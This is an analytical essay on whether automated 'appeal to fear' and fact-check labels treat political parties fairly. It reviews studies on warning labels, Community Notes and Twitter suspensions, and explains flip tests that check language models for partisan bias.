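Warning labels may work even on readers who think the labeller sides with their opponents. Martel and Rand (2024) tested this for professional fact-checkers in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, pooling 21 experiments with 14,133 participants, some of whom saw warnings on most of the false posts.

| Effect of the warnings on false posts | All participants | Those with low trust in fact-checkers |
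|---|---|---|
| Reduction in belief | 28% | 13% |
| Reduction in willingness to share | 25% | 17% |

So distrust roughly halved the effect on belief without removing or reversing it. That is encouraging, but these warnings were nearly always correct and marked posts as false. A technique label is milder and much more often wrong. A reader who already distrusts a labeller may also react differently after seeing it make an obvious mistake about her own side, and experiments with accurate warnings could not test this. Because American Republicans distrust fact-checkers more than Democrats do, the same warning will on average have less effect on Republicans.

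Readers can also accept a correction of their own candidate. Nyhan, Porter and colleagues (2020), in *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, showed Americans part of a 2016 speech in which Donald Trump suggested that crime was rising. Some participants also read a fact-check with official figures showing a long-term fall. Trump supporters who read it held more accurate beliefs about crime but thought no worse of him. A voter can learn that a candidate got a number wrong and still prefer him for other reasons, so this result doesn't mean the fact-check failed.

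A technique label may not fare as well. Supporters could learn a figure from the fact-check, but "appeal to fear" doesn't give them one, and a supporter who thinks the danger is real may reply that people ought to be afraid. Adding an explanation may help. In *Community notes increase trust in social media fact-checking* (2024), Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs report that Americans on both sides of politics found notes with an explanation more trustworthy than warnings without one.

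### Three different things called bias

Suppose a tool puts 80 "appeal to fear" labels on one party's leaflets and 40 on its rival's. The first party will call the tool biased, which could mean any of three things. The situation in each row would produce these same counts.

| Cause | Fear appeals each party published | Fear appeals the tool read | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal treatment | 100 and 100 | 100 and 100 | 80 and 40 |
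| Uneven targets | 100 and 100 | 100 and 50 | 80 and 40 |
| Unequal conduct | 100 and 50 | 100 and 50 | 80 and 40 |

A tool may label one party more often than another for any of three reasons, and readers can't tell which from the number of labels alone. The first is unequal treatment, where the tool applies a stricter standard to one party's sentences. The second is uneven targets, where the tool applies the same standard to every sentence it checks but checks only half of one party's leaflets. Critics accused the Institute for Propaganda Analysis mainly of this fault. The third is unequal conduct, where the tool treats everyone alike but one party uses fear twice as often.

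In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, Mosleh and colleagues (2024) studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users from October 2020, half of whom had shared a pro-Trump hashtag and half a pro-Biden one. By mid-2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of the Trump group and 4.5 percent of the Biden group. Many conservatives took gaps like this as proof of discrimination.

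But the Trump group had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. Since fact-checkers might be biased, the researchers also had politically balanced groups of ordinary people judge the sites, and the difference remained when they counted only the Republicans' judgements. A rule against sharing such sites would therefore have led to more suspensions of Trump supporters even if Twitter had applied it without regard to party. This makes the gap in suspensions poor evidence of unequal treatment. The study does not prove that Twitter applied its rules neutrally, since the company could have treated the two groups unequally even though they also behaved differently.

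Community Notes produces a similar gap. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation on X's Community Notes*, found 2.3 times as many flagged posts by Republicans as by Democrats. Partisan judging can't explain the gap, because each note needed approval from people on both sides. But volunteers choose which posts to write about, and part of the gap might exist because more of them checked Republicans' posts. They would then find more Republican errors even if every published note were fair.

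By the same reasoning, comparing NewsGuard's average scores for conservative and liberal sites would not show whether Ferguson is right. A lower conservative average could reflect worse sites, and an analyst could produce equal averages by being lenient with the worse side. The explanation that one side is labelled more because it behaves worse is harder to test for technique labels than it was for Mosleh and his colleagues, because Republicans and Democrats largely agreed about which news sites were poor but may agree much less about which fears are exaggerated.

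### Swapping the party

Unequal treatment is the easiest of the three to test in software. In a flip test, the tester changes the party, organisation or cause in a text, leaves the rest alone, and checks whether the judgement changes. For example:

- "Burglary has doubled under this Republican mayor, and if she wins again no family will be safe."
- "Burglary has doubled under this Democratic mayor, and if she wins again no family will be safe."

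The two sentences appeal equally to fear, so a fair tool labels both or neither. One pair proves little, because a language model may give different answers to the same text on different days. Suppose a tester runs 200 pairs. The tool labels both versions in 110 pairs and neither in 60. In the other 30, it labels only the attack on the Republican 22 times and only the attack on the Democrat 8 times. If party made no difference, those 30 should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 1.6 percent of the time. The tool seems more likely to label an attack on a Republican than the same attack on a Democrat.

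Language models fail tests of this kind. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (2025), Germani and Spitale asked four models how far they agreed with 4,800 short texts on 24 subjects, and changed only what they told the models about the author. When they named no author, the models agreed with one another more than 90 percent of the time. When they attributed the same texts to a Chinese author, all four models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, agreed with the texts less.

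Swapping the cause is harder, because the two texts can't be identical. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay supporting a left-wing position and one for an essay supporting its right-wing counterpart. The main grader, itself a Claude model, scored how even-handed the two answers were. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 96, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Meta's Llama 4 66. The companies have since replaced most of these systems. The test covered how models write and argue, and a model that writes equally good essays for both sides might still mark one side's essays more harshly.

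A developer can remove some of this risk without measuring it. Detecting an appeal to fear rarely requires knowing the speaker's party, so the developer could replace names and parties with neutral placeholders before the model processes the text. This would not work for labels about missing context or hidden sponsors, where the speaker's identity matters.

Flip tests also have limits. They can't detect whether a tool is applied to one side's texts more often, because the tester supplies the texts. They can also miss a slant in the categories. If the instructions define an appeal to fear with examples about crime and immigration but none about climate change or abortion bans, the tool may pass every party swap and still label one side more. Some swaps also change how plausible a claim is. A claim that a Republican mayor plans to expand gun control is more surprising than the same claim about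 a Democrat, so a tool that judges plausibility could reasonably treat the two differently.

### One model's labels for millions of readers

In the invented flip test, the tool labelled 132 of the 200 attacks on Republicans and 118 of the 200 attacks on Democrats. Hardly any reader would notice the difference. But if one company's tool checked a million such attacks on each party and labelled them at the same rates, attacks on Republicans would receive 70,000 more labels. A thousand human annotators also have leanings, but these differ and partly cancel out, whereas a single model applies the same leaning everywhere it is used. An update could also reverse that leaning overnight, even if nobody had changed a rule.

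A single widely used labeller may also be the easiest kind to check, provided that the company lets outsiders run the tests and keeps old versions available for comparison. A tester can run a model through the same 200 pairs every week in minutes, which nobody could do with a thousand annotators.

A tool whose labels are controlled by one company is also the easiest kind for a government to pressure. In July 2026 the FTC was collecting comments on a proposed policy statement about AI accuracy. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, a fierce critic of the agency, argues that it would let the FTC punish companies whose systems give answers it considers "woke". Even if he is wrong, a government that disliked a popular tool's labels would need to pressure only one company, and a future government could push the same company the other way. Community Notes spreads the judging among many people, though X still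 controls the formula.

Publishing methods helps with some of this. X publishes its code and ratings, so the researchers who compared human and AI notes could run part of the official scoring code on the programme's entire history. Outsiders can therefore find out that one side's notes are failing, or that fewer notes are getting through. NewsGuard publishes its criteria and reasons, which lets a site dispute a particular score. This did not prevent the dispute with the FTC, because Ferguson objected to how advertisers used the scores as well as to how analysts reached them. Publishing a language model's prompt reveals less than publishing a formula, because nobody can work out the label from the prompt by hand. A published log of everything the tool read, including the passages it left unmarked, would be more useful because it would reveal uneven targeting.

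Forethought thinks a related tool, which would track how reliable public figures' statements are, would probably need auditable methods. It also expects unreliable sources to attack the tool and perhaps create rivals. If they do, publishing the methods will give honest critics better evidence but won't stop dishonest ones from attacking it.

Another answer is to let readers choose. The social network Bluesky lets its users subscribe to labelling services that other people run. With enough choice, no company could decide for everyone what counts as manipulation, and a reader who thought one service was biased could drop it. But she could also subscribe to a service that labels only the other party's content. In the experiment by Aslett and colleagues, the people who gained most from NewsGuard's extension were heavy readers of unreliable sites, but they had installed it because researchers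 asked them to, and they might be the least likely to choose it on their own.

A browser could combine choice with bridging by showing a label by default only when two services that usually disagree have both marked the passage. A conservative service and a progressive one might both mark an altered quotation. They would probably disagree about most appeals to fear, especially during an election campaign, so readers would see few labels then.
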